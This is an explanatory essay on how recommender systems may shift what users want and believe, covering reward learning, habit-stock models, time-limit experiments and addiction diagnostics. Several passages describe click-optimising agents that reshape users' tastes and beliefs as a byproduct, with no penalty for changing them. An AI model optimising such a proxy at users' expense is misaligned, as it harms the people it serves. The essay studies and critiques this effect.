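# How software agents change what their users want and believe: behavioural addiction and political polarisation

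## What is a second-order effect of a software agent?

A recommender system is a program that selects and orders content for a user from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. These programs choose the videos on YouTube's home page, the posts in the "For You" feed of X (formerly Twitter) and the products an online shop displays first. They save people a lot of searching. The company running the system sets its goal, and whether the system meets it depends on what the user does next.

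In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) treat recommender systems as one kind of intelligent software agent. They use the term for any program that uses a model of its environment to choose actions that further its goal, and updates the model from the results. In the cases they study, the environment includes a person. Other examples include fitness trackers that time their reminders, video games that adapt to the player, and the auctions that place advertisements on web pages.

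Prolonged contact with such an agent may change what a person wants (their utility function, U) and what they believe and how strongly (which the model represents as probabilities, P). Burr and his co-authors call these lasting changes second-order effects. Their two main cases are behavioural addiction and political polarisation.

### Recommendation, choice and learning

The agent and the user interact in a cycle. The agent chooses which items to show and in what order, and the user picks one or leaves. That choice determines the agent's reward and gives the agent new data about the user, which it uses to adjust its model before the next round.

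X has published enough of its code to show what the reward looks like in practice. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the version that the company released in March 2023. For each request the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple model thins out this pool. A neural network then estimates, for every remaining post, the probability that this user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The final score is a weighted sum:

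S = Σ_k w_k p_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability of engagement of type k, and w_k is the weight that X gives to that type. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted for as much as 27 expected likes. In August 2026 X published new weights, which reduced the weight of a reply to 5.0, but the score was still a weighted sum.

Engagement means observable use of this kind, such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Platforms have changed which kind of engagement they reward. YouTube moved from click-through rate (the share of displayed links that users click) to watch time and session length around 2011–2012. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), one explanation is that rewarding click-through rate had encouraged misleading titles and thumbnails. Researchers still disagree on whether watch time is a better guide to satisfaction or just favours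 videos that people find hard to stop watching.

The underlying problem is that engineers use engagement, such as clicks, as a proxy for relevance. Burr and colleagues point out that the technical literature often treats "maximise relevance" and "maximise clicks" as the same goal. But a click shows only that the user found the item rewarding enough to click, not why.

Two audits suggest the gap is real. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm selected for each user with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

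Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, scored posts in the feeds of 715 US users for basic values, such as tradition or caring, and compared the scores with the users' own stated values. Posts from followed accounts matched the users' values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a weak negative correlation with the users' values, at −0.15. Replies, which carry the most weight in the algorithm's ranking score, matched users' stated values much less well than likes and reposts did. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and then receive more of them, but they have not tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 participants. In a replication, the negative correlation held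 for Democrats but turned slightly positive for Republicans.

The audits show that people's survey answers differ from their clicks, and that the ranking mostly follows the clicks. Neither audit proves that the survey answers are true and the clicks misleading. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, because people may tell a researcher what sounds good and then behave otherwise.

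### A model of one choice

To sort out the ways in which an agent can influence a user, Burr and colleagues start from a standard formula in decision theory, the expected utility of an action:

EU(a, s_i) = Σ_j P(s_j | a, s_i) U(a, s_j)

Suppose a user, Ana, opens a video site at ten in the evening. The state s_i is her situation, including the late hour and the page in front of her. Her possible actions a are to watch a cooking lesson, watch a prank clip, or close the site. Each action can lead to different outcomes s_j, so the lesson may teach her something or bore her. P(s_j | a, s_i) is the probability she assigns to an outcome if she takes that action in that situation, and U(a, s_j) is the value she places on that outcome. The formula multiplies each outcome's probability by its value and adds up the results.

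Suppose Ana gives the lesson a 0.7 chance of being useful (value 6) and a 0.3 chance of being dull (value −2). Its expected utility is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−2) = 3.6. She gives the prank clip a 0.9 chance of amusing her (value 3) and a 0.1 chance of not amusing her (value −1), so its expected utility is 2.6. Closing the site and going to bed has a guaranteed value of 2. Ana watches the lesson because it has the highest expected utility.

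People have limited time and information, so they rely on rules of thumb instead of doing this arithmetic. The economist Herbert Simon studied this as bounded rationality. The model is still useful here because it keeps what Ana believes separate from what she wants.

The same formula describes the agent. Its actions are the items it could show, and the outcomes are Ana's responses. If a click has utility 1 and any other response has utility 0, the expected utility of showing an item is the probability that Ana clicks on it. Ana's utility function and beliefs can both change, but the agent's designers fix its utility function, so learning changes only its beliefs.

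### First-order effects

Burr and colleagues begin with first-order effects, in which a software agent influences a single choice while the user's U and P stay fixed. They divide these effects into coercion, deception and persuasion. Persuasion is any influence that involves neither coercion nor deception, and it takes the form of trading or nudging.

| Form of influence | How it works on the user's choice | Example |
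|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Removes an action or attaches a condition to it | A promotional video that the user cannot skip |
| Deception | Gives a false picture of what an action will bring | A clickbait headline on an empty article |
| Persuasion: trading | Offers an option that benefits both user and agent | A shop that wins a sale by finding the user the best deal |
| Persuasion: nudging | Exploits predictable biases, without lying or changing the payoffs | A pre-selected option that most people leave as it is |

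The borders are not always sharp. Antitrust regulators examining Facebook's terms in Germany had to consider whether fear of social isolation had coerced people into handing over their data or left them free to refuse. Nudges can work for a person, as when a tracker reminds its owner of a bedtime they chose, or against them, as when a design exploits social pressure to get them to share an article. Nudges can also have large effects. In studies of 3.5 million people cited by the 2018 paper, advertisements matched to a person's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

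The scheme is somewhat loose. Its summary describes persuasion as control through changes in attitudes and beliefs, yet lists it among effects on a user who stays constant. Clickbait also changes a belief, if only until the page loads. Duration seems a better way to distinguish the two kinds of effect. A first-order effect ends once the choice is made, while a second-order effect persists and shapes later choices, including ones unrelated to the agent.

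### Second-order effects

After the site has shown Ana many good prank clips over some months, she values an amusing one at 5 instead of 3. The clip's expected utility rises to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.4, which is higher than the cooking lesson's 3.6, so she watches the clip. She chooses it because her U has changed, not because anything on the page tricked or forced her that evening. In the 2018 framework, behavioural addiction is the extreme case of such a change, and habit formation is one route towards it.

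P can also change. Suppose Ana also gets her news from a feed that mostly offers articles she agrees with, and comes to think that nearly everyone shares her opinion. She wants the same things as before, but she now overestimates her candidate's chances and may not bother to vote. Her mistake comes from selection neglect, the tendency to treat selected content as a fair sample of the world.

Burr and colleagues attribute both changes to the fact that people, like software agents, are learning systems. Every recommendation gives the user information about the world and a potential reward, such as entertainment. The information influences the user's beliefs, and the reward teaches the user where to look for more. An agent that only selects content therefore shapes both, whether or not anyone designed it to.

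### Positive and negative feedback

A single recommendation is unlikely to change anybody much, but the worry is that the effects of many recommendations accumulate. To address this, the framework draws on control theory, the study of how one system steers another.

In a negative feedback loop, a change sets off a response that cancels it. For example, someone asks a search engine a question and leaves once they have the answer, because their need has been met. In a positive feedback loop, a change strengthens its own cause, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. Political polarisation and behavioural addiction both have this second form. In polarisation, a reader clicks on articles that fit their political beliefs, and the recommender supplies more of the same. The reader's beliefs shift towards what they read, and they next click on slightly more extreme articles.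 In addiction, a user finds a type of video rewarding and comes back for it. The recommender learns from this what to offer, and the user comes back more often.

The change caused by a positive feedback loop can level off. Suppose that each extra point in the share of prank clips in Ana's feed raises her clicking on them by g points, and that each extra point of clicking raises their share by h points. An initial rise of d points in the share then causes a further rise of gh × d, then (gh)² × d, and so on. If gh is below 1, the total change settles at d / (1 − gh). The loop doubles the initial rise when gh is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when gh is 0.9. If gh is 1 or more, the change keeps growing until something else stops it, such as the number of hours in an evening. Showing that a loop matters therefore requires measuring its strength as well as showing that it exists.

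The loop also explains how an agent can change its user without anyone intending it. The designers reward the agent for clicks, so it learns which items this user clicks on and shows them. Each item may be honest and welcome, and each recommendation would look like an ordinary trade if inspected on its own. But the user is learning too, and the agent keeps adjusting its model as the user changes. If the user's new tastes produce more clicks, the reward goes up. The reward includes no penalty for changing the user because it does not refer to the user's beliefs or wants.

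*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also notes that interaction can change what people want, either intentionally or as a byproduct of optimisation. Its example is a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment, shows more and more short, fast videos, and may in time leave its users less able to enjoy anything long. The paper accepts that changing preferences are a normal part of life. Its concern is with shifts that are large or rapid and come mainly from the system, especially if they leave the person worse off. Calling a change a second-order effect therefore does not settle whether it is harmful.

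### Addiction and polarisation

Both of the main cases have everyday names that cover several different things.

Behavioural addiction means impaired control over an activity that continues despite harm, with no drug involved. The medical review *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan* gives gambling disorder and gaming disorder as examples, and requires that the behaviour cause distress or interfere with the person's functioning. Doing something a lot is not enough. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* stresses this point and reports a dispute over whether binge-watching and heavy smartphone use count as addictions. Addiction is therefore much narrower than a change in U. Ana, for example, has come to like prank clips more, but she may be able to stop watching them.

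Political polarisation has at least two meanings. Issue polarisation is a divergence of opinion on policies. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, which *The evolving study of political polarization* describes as emotional hostility rooted in partisan identity. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a group, typically from 0 to 100. Two neighbours can agree on taxes and still rate each other's party at 10. Studies often blur this distinction, and *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* reports that two-thirds of them fail to define affective polarisation. The distinction also matters for the framework because a change in P captures a shift in factual or political opinion fairly well, but captures hostility less well, since hostility is only partly a matter of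 belief.

Burr and colleagues (2018) did not claim to have shown that software agents were causing behavioural addiction or political polarisation. They judged the evidence on addiction insufficient. One study had found signs of addictive Facebook use, but it examined college students and used modified criteria for substance dependence, and several reviews had concluded that addiction was unproven.

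The findings that Burr and his co-authors surveyed on polarisation were mixed. Researchers working with Facebook found that its ranking slightly reduced the amount of opposing content people saw, but that people's own choice of friends reduced it more. Flaxman, Goel and Rao studied the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Reading articles through social media or search was associated with greater ideological segregation, but also with greater exposure to opposing views. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that polarisation in the United States had grown more among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39, who use the internet far more. Burr and his co-authors thought social media might still have contributed to the rise, but that it needed some additional explanation.

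## How can repeated exposure change what a user wants?

In the earlier example, Ana came to value an amusing prank clip at 5 instead of 3 after months of watching. Psychologists explain such shifts as learning from rewards, while economists explain them by assuming that past use raises the desire for present use. Economists have also tried to measure how much people use social media beyond what they intended, and one prominent estimate attributes 31% of use to self-control problems.

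### Learning from rewards

The central quantity in reward learning is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward they expected. A positive error raises the expectation and a negative error lowers it:

V_new = V_old + α (R − V_old)

Here V is the expected reward, R is the reward received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Ana expects a reward of 3 from a prank clip, the site keeps showing her clips with a reward of 5, and her learning rate is 0.2. The first clip raises her expectation to 3.4, and after ten clips it is about 4.8. The error, R − V, shrinks with each clip.

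Variable rewards stop the errors from shrinking. If half the clips are worth 8 to Ana and half are worth nothing, her expectation stays around 4, but every clip is about 4 better or worse than she expected. She also learns little about the next clip from a dull one, so she has no strong reason to stop.

Repetition can also link the behaviour to a cue, such as a notification sound or the moment of waking up. The cue then prompts the action before the person considers whether it is worthwhile. Psychologists call an action habitual when it has become automatic in this way and persists even when it conflicts with the person's goals.

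Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people respond to likes as laboratory animals respond to food. A rat in a Skinner box (a cage with a lever that releases food) presses faster when food comes at a higher rate, because each pause then costs it more. The researchers treated posting as the lever press and likes as the food. They analysed about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. In their model, the net reward from a post is:

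δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

R is the number of likes, τ is the time since the previous post, C is the effort that posting takes for this person, and R̄ is the average reward rate they have come to expect. Posting again quickly takes effort, and waiting means missing out on likes. For a given R, the net reward is highest when τ = √(C/R̄), so if the average reward rate quadruples, the best waiting time halves. People in the model drift towards this waiting time by trial and error rather than by calculating it.

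The learning model fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which likes had no effect. They waited about 18% less time between posts, a difference of roughly eight hours, when the average reward rate was high. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. In a follow-up experiment, 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that appeared to come from other participants. They waited about 11% longer between posts when each post earned 0–9 likes than when it earned 10–19.

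The experiment shows that likes can cause people to post sooner, but not that likes make people want likes more. Someone who posts more often when likes are plentiful may value each like as much as before and have learned only that posting brings more likes, which is a change in belief (P) and not in the utility function (U). The study also covers posting, whereas a recommender mostly influences what people watch and read. Lindström and his co-authors add that their data do not directly address whether heavy use is addictive.

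Habit seems to explain some posting behaviour that reward learning does not. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users timed their posts. The best one, which also fitted better than the 2021 model, combined reward learning with a habit component that repeats a person's recent posting pace regardless of likes. Frequent posters relied somewhat more on habit, but the association was weak and could mean either that posting builds habits or that habitual people post more. Turner and her co-authors suggest that intermittent rewards and endlessly scrolling feeds may strengthen habits, but their study did not test this.

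Younger users and women responded more to likes, while older users and men were more habitual. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* found a similar age difference. Adolescents on Instagram had a higher learning rate than adults, and adolescents in an experiment felt worse than adults after their likes fell. Turner and her co-authors found no relationship between wellbeing and either habit or reward learning.

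### Rational addiction and the habit stock

The economic account starts with Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their theory, consuming something today raises the demand for it tomorrow, and the consumer takes this into account. A smoker who expects cigarettes to become expensive next year would therefore start cutting down now. On this view a habit is a rational choice, whether it is smoking or practising the piano, which also becomes more attractive with repetition.

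Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, keep the habit but drop the perfect foresight. Their model gives each person a habit stock s, a quantity that accumulates past use x and fades over time:

s_{t+1} = ρ (s_t + x_t)

The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much carries over from one period to the next. The parameter λ is the number of minutes of use that each unit of stock adds. With three-week periods, the researchers estimated ρ at 0.299 and λ at 1.15.

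Suppose Ana is ill for three weeks and watches 60 minutes a day more than usual, then recovers. The model gives these amounts above her normal level:

| Period | Extra habit stock at the start | Extra use, minutes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ill) | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.299 × (0 + 60) = 17.9 | 1.15 × 17.9 = 20.6 |
| 3 | 0.299 × (17.9 + 20.6) = 11.5 | 1.15 × 11.5 = 13.2 |

More than a month after her illness began, she still watches 13 extra minutes a day, and the excess continues to shrink. The same arithmetic applies to a temporary cut in use.

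The model also includes a self-control problem, in which people use something more than they wanted to beforehand. When the moment comes, they choose as if each hour were worth γ dollars more than they had judged in advance. They may be partly unaware of both the temptation and the habit. They can underestimate how tempted they will be, and they can choose as if today's use had no effect on tomorrow's desire. Becker and Murphy's rational consumer is the special case with no temptation and full attention to the habit.

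### The 2020 experiment

To estimate these quantities, Allcott and his co-authors recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020, through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the 1,933 people in the final analysis averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps.

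The researchers offered a random quarter of participants money to cut their use for three weeks. They paid $50 for each hour cut from a person's daily average, up to $150, which works out at $2.50 per hour avoided. They announced the payments three weeks in advance to see whether participants would cut down in preparation.

| Three-week period | Effect of the payment, minutes per day |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before payments | −5 |
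| During payments | −56 (39%) |
| First three weeks after payments | −19 |
| Following three weeks | −12 |

Participants' use stayed lower after the payments ended, as one would expect if use is habit-forming. They had predicted this lasting effect quite accurately, yet they did little to prepare for the payments. Their use fell by five minutes before the payments started, but most of that drop came soon after the announcement, whereas people trying to weaken a habit would have cut down most just before the payments started. In the second half of the period between the announcement and the payments, the drop was only 2 minutes, about 12% of what the model predicts for fully forward-looking people. People seem to know that use is habit-forming but to ignore this when they use their phones.

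Separately, a random 60% of participants could set daily time limits on their own apps. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit immediately, but most could postpone it, in some cases after a delay. Although no one was paid to set limits, 89% set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use at some point, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. When offered money to give up the feature for three weeks, people valued it at $4.20 on average.

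People who simply enjoy an app have no reason to pay for help in using it less, so willingness to pay for that help is good evidence of a self-control problem. Participants also underestimated the problem. Those with neither payments nor limits used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they predicted, even though each survey had just reminded them of their recent use.

Both treatments lowered scores on a questionnaire about addictive phone use. The payments also raised a wellbeing index slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. With the limits, the index rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

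### How the model reaches 31%

The time limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The researchers assume that limits remove all temptation, so they treat this reduction as the immediate effect of temptation. They use the payments to express this effect in money. A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so a cut of 24.3 minutes corresponds to a temptation of $1.09 an hour.

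The habit stock then amplifies the effect. If Ana watches one extra minute every day indefinitely, her stock settles ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.43, above its old level. That increase adds 1.15 × 0.43, or 0.49, minutes of use. This is a positive feedback loop of the kind described earlier, with a loop strength of 0.49, so the long-run effect of temptation is 24.3 / (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

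About half of the 31% thus comes from direct measurement, and the rest from projecting the habit forward. The researchers point out a weakness in the projection. If the habit stock works as modelled, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as old habits faded. Instead, it shrank a little, to 19 minutes in the last week. Motivation to keep using the limits may have faded faster than the habit, or habits may respond differently to limits than to prices. The estimate of λ is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.31.

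Other assumptions probably make the figure too low. Limits that people can postpone are unlikely to remove all temptation. Most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave larger effects, as did reweighting the volunteers to resemble the US population. The experiment also took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were using their phones more than usual.

In *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song write that many people are addicted to social media. By "addicted" they mean that people have a habit combined with a self-control problem, which is a looser standard than a clinical diagnosis. They stress that people differ widely, with self-control problems accounting for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate that these problems cost American users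 about $20 billion a year, but note that a single platform may provide users with benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Short videos have become far more common since 2020, so today's figures could be quite different.

### Changed tastes, weak self-control or a good find?

Suppose Ana used to watch ten minutes of prank videos a night and now watches an hour. Her tastes may have changed, so that past watching makes each new clip more enjoyable. She may have weak self-control and keep watching long after she meant to stop. Or she may have discovered that the clips are better than she had assumed, which would change her beliefs but not her tastes.

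Asking Ana in advance how long she plans to watch helps to identify a self-control problem. If she plans ten minutes and watches an hour, temptation is the likely reason. If she plans an hour, watches an hour and doesn't want a time limit, her tastes or her beliefs have probably changed. It is harder to tell which of the two changed, but one could test this by first giving a new user accurate information about the clips. Someone who only needed to learn how good the clips are would watch for an hour from the first night, while someone whose tastes had to change would need exposure to the clips first.

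The payments in the 2020 experiment do not separate these explanations. Allcott and his co-authors acknowledge that the lasting effect could also come from learning followed by forgetting, from online friendships that lapse without upkeep, or from cues. Some participants may also have found better things to do with their evenings. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence of weak self-control than of changed tastes. Weak self-control contributes to a second-order effect when the extra use builds up the habit stock, but it is not one in itself, because the app may only be exploiting a weakness the person already had.

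Short videos seem particularly good at exploiting this weakness. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studied an American platform that sells dramas in episodes of about a minute. According to an updated abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), Bao inferred viewers' plans from how much credit they bought, and paying users watched 82% more than they had intended. Bao estimates that temptation reaches about 11 minutes ahead on average, up from 6.6 minutes in the 2025 version. Most of a two-hour film is therefore beyond temptation's reach when someone decides whether to start it, while a one-minute episode is entirely within it. This effect comes from the length of the videos and would exist without personalised recommendations.

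The 2026 brief similarly distinguishes addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both increase the time people spend, but people choosing in advance would welcome the engaging features and reject the addictive ones.

### Time limits as a remedy

Time limits suit this problem because they let people act on their own earlier judgement. They also don't affect people who are content with their phone use, and 42% of participants in the 2020 experiment said they used their phones the right amount. But only about 5% already used an app to limit their use. The researchers helped participants set their limits, and they expect just offering the feature would have had less effect. About 12 of the 22 minutes saved went to other apps on the same phone.

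Limits also have to be neither too strict nor too easy to override. People may abandon limits they can never relax, but most built-in phone tools let them dismiss a limit immediately. A compromise is to make users wait a few minutes before extending a limit, so that they decide when the temptation is weaker. Allcott and his co-authors tried delays of 2, 5 and 20 minutes and were still analysing the results when they published their brief. If Bao's 11-minute estimate applies more widely, a two-minute delay would be too short to escape temptation. Allcott and his co-authors also suggest that platforms could prompt people to set limits, or set default limits that users can change. Bao's simulations also support default limits, as well as breaks and longer episodes.

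### The algorithm or the platform?

The 2020 experiment measured the use of whole apps, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from algorithmic selection. Web browsers, which accounted for 44 of the 153 minutes, are not recommender systems, although people can reach recommender-driven sites through them.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) isolated the effect of personalisation on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For a month, 2 million randomly chosen users received random posts instead of personalised ones, while 6 million kept the usual feed. Random posts reduced total time on the platform by 35% and the number of posts viewed by 14%. Personalisation therefore keeps people on the platform. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) similarly found in an experiment that X's algorithmic feed raised engagement. But a random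 feed is also worse, so the drop in Kalra's experiment does not show how much of the lost time people would have wanted to spend.

Kalra found little sign that tastes had changed. She focused mainly on "toxic" posts, which attacked India's Muslim minority. Users of the random feed saw 27% fewer of these posts but were 18% more likely to share each one they saw. Those with the strongest taste for such posts also spent more time on other apps. Kalra concludes that behaviour depends mostly on people's existing tastes. However, her model assumes that preferences are fixed, so it cannot be evidence that they are. A month without personalisation may also be too short to undo tastes formed over years.

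*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a more direct comparison on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Researchers paid one group to turn off personalisation for four weeks and another to stop using the app. Afterwards, the group that had turned off personalisation used Douyin less and thought worse of it than the control group did. The group that had stopped using the app showed no significant change in later use.

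This result differs from the habit-stock model's prediction that four weeks of abstinence should weaken a habit more than four weeks with a duller feed. Perhaps people who used the app without personalisation learned how ordinary it is that way, which those who stayed away did not. Two newer experiments could test the result. Gao (2025), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, registered a similar comparison that uses phone records to measure screen time. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a trial with 700 TikTok users in which one group turned off personalisation for two weeks. Its outcomes include problematic use.

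If selection does strengthen habits, changing the selection might weaken them. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used economic theory and two large datasets to simulate addictive short-video use, and found that more varied recommendations reduced it in the simulation. It is not yet known whether real users would respond the same way.

A field experiment has shown that an intervention can backfire because the recommender also learns from it. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night use of a short-video platform. The campaign instead raised late-night use by 14.75%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo attributes this to the recommender adjusting its selection after users responded strongly to the content that the campaign promoted. A lasting change in use may therefore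 reflect what the recommender has learned about its users, even if their tastes have not changed. This could also explain part of the lasting effect in the 2020 experiment, since the apps' recommenders kept learning while people were being paid to stay away.

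## Is heavy use of social media an addiction?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems, which does not mean that 31% of users are ill. A clinical diagnosis of addiction requires more than a self-control problem, and as of late 2026 neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists a diagnosis of social media addiction.

### What a diagnosis requires

The closest existing diagnosis is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization (WHO) included in ICD-11, the current edition of its International Classification of Diseases. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person with the disorder has impaired control over gaming, gives it priority over other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing, or plays more, despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair the person's life, for example at home, school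 or work, and will normally have been evident for at least 12 months.

The definition doesn't specify a number of hours, so someone who plays for five hours a day but keeps up with work and friends does not have the disorder. The distinction between heavy use and problematic use also seems to matter for social media. *Social Media Use in Youth*, a resource document of the American Psychiatric Association (Velez, Rached and colleagues, 2026), cites a meta-analysis in which young people whose use was intense but not problematic reported more support from friends than less active users did. Problematic users were less satisfied with life and school.

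Velez and his co-authors describe a teaching case of problematic use. Sam, aged 15, spends six to eight hours a day on social media, mostly in anime fan communities. He sleeps badly, his grades are falling, and he becomes more anxious when his parents try to limit his screen time. He meets most of the ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder if social media is substituted for games. However, he began seeing less of his friends only six months ago, and the diagnosis usually requires symptoms to last at least 12 months.

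A psychiatrist could not diagnose Sam with "social media addiction" in any case, because problematic social media use is not an official diagnosis in ICD-11 or in DSM-5-TR, the American manual, as Velez and his co-authors confirm. *The Problematic Behaviour Scale (PBS-5)* explains that the only behavioural addiction in DSM-5-TR is gambling disorder, and that the manual includes internet gaming disorder only for research. ICD-11 also has a residual category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests that problematic social media use may belong there. *Validation of the english assessment of criteria for specific internet-use disorders (ACSID-11)* mentions the same proposal but cautions that there is still too little evidence about the specific features of such a disorder.

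### How addiction scales work

Without an agreed diagnosis, researchers mostly use questionnaires. The most popular is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which has six questions about the past year. It rests on a theory that all addictions share six components. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, matched each component to the ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder:

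| Component | What the Bergen question asks about | Equivalent in ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Spending a lot of time thinking about social media | None |
| Tolerance | Feeling an urge to use it more and more | None |
| Mood modification | Using it to forget personal problems | None |
| Relapse | Trying to cut down without success | Impaired control |
| Withdrawal | Becoming restless or troubled when prohibited from using it | None |
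| Conflict | Using it so much that work or studies suffer | Functional impairment |

Each answer scores from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so totals run from 6 to 30. Some researchers count a total of 19 or more as problematic, and others use 24. A person can reach 19 by answering "sometimes" to five questions and "often" to one. Reaching 24 takes an average answer of "often". Someone who answers "very rarely" to the questions on relapse and conflict, and "very often" to the other four, scores 22 and so passes the lower cut-off with hardly any sign of impaired control or harm.

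A clinical study from China suggests that the lower cut-off of 19 points on the Bergen scale is much too low for regular users. In *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 patients aged 12 to 19 who had come to two hospitals because of excessive internet use. Psychiatrists had diagnosed them with problematic social media use by applying the ICD-11 gaming criteria to social media. The patients averaged 27.5 points. A comparison group of 81 regular users without the disorder averaged 19.5, so the lower cut-off would class a typical regular user as problematic.

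Even a fairly accurate test overestimates how common a rare condition is. Xie and her co-authors also tried the American criteria for gaming disorder, which require five symptoms out of nine. 79 of the 81 patients met these criteria, but so did 13 of the 81 regular users. If 30 out of 1,000 regular users had the disorder, a test with these rates would identify about 29 of them, along with 156 of the other 970. A survey using the test would therefore put the prevalence at 18.5% instead of 3%, and only about one in six of the people it identified would have the disorder.

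Published estimates vary widely. In *Hooked on virtual social life*, 5% of the sample scored 19 or more on the Bergen scale. Velez and his co-authors cite a meta-analysis of 507 studies that estimated the worldwide rate of social media "addiction" at 17%. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a survey in Singapore that classed 29.5% of university students as at risk. These studies used different measures and covered different populations, so the cut-off doesn't explain all of the variation.

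### People who call themselves addicted

A 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood describes a survey of 380 American adults who used Instagram. Of these, 18% believed they were addicted, but only 2% met the criteria, which concerned mainly withdrawal symptoms and problems in daily life. Anderson and Wood conclude that frequent use is usually a habit, and suggest that people have picked up the word "addiction" from the media. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) summarises the paper and collects reactions from other psychologists.

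They then tested whether thinking about addiction itself affects people, in an experiment with 824 participants. One group reflected on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about control and guilt, and the other group only answered the questions. The first group felt less in control of their use and guiltier about it. In the terms of the 2018 framework, the addiction label changed what people believed about themselves.

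Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the lower figure is imprecise. The participants were also 44 on average, and Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, recommends repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30. The experiment measured how much control people felt just after the exercise. A longer study would be needed to find out whether they went on to use Instagram more, or whether years of headlines about addiction have a similar effect.

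### Addictive use among adolescents

The most prominent evidence on younger users comes from Xiao, Meng, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They followed 4,285 American children for four years, starting at an average age of 10. In the second, third and fourth years, the children completed questionnaires about addictive use of social media, phones and video games. A statistical model then grouped children whose scores had developed in similar ways.

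For addictive use of social media, the model divided the children into three groups: low, increasing and high-peaking. The increasing group made up 31.3% of the children. For mobile phones, 24.6% showed increasing addictive use. Children in the increasing group for social media had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of those in the low group (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85), and those in the high-peaking group had 2.39 times the risk. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict these outcomes.

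The 31.3% is the share of children whose questionnaire scores rose. A score can rise a good deal without reaching the level of a disorder, so the figure is not a rate of addiction. *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time, Linked to Youth*, from Xiao's own institution, Weill Cornell Medicine, acknowledges that the risk ratios don't establish a cause. Compulsive use could make children more distressed, distressed children could turn to their phones for relief, or trouble at home could lead to both.

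WBHM's *Screen addiction and suicidal behaviors are linked for teens, a study shows* quotes Jason Nagata, a paediatrician who was not an author of the study, saying that signs of addiction predict poor mental health better than screen time does. This fits the clinical view that loss of control matters more than hours. But the comparison is uneven, because the data on screen time come from the start of the study and the data on addictive use from two to four years later. A ten-year-old's screen time may be a poor guide to the same child's social media use at 13.

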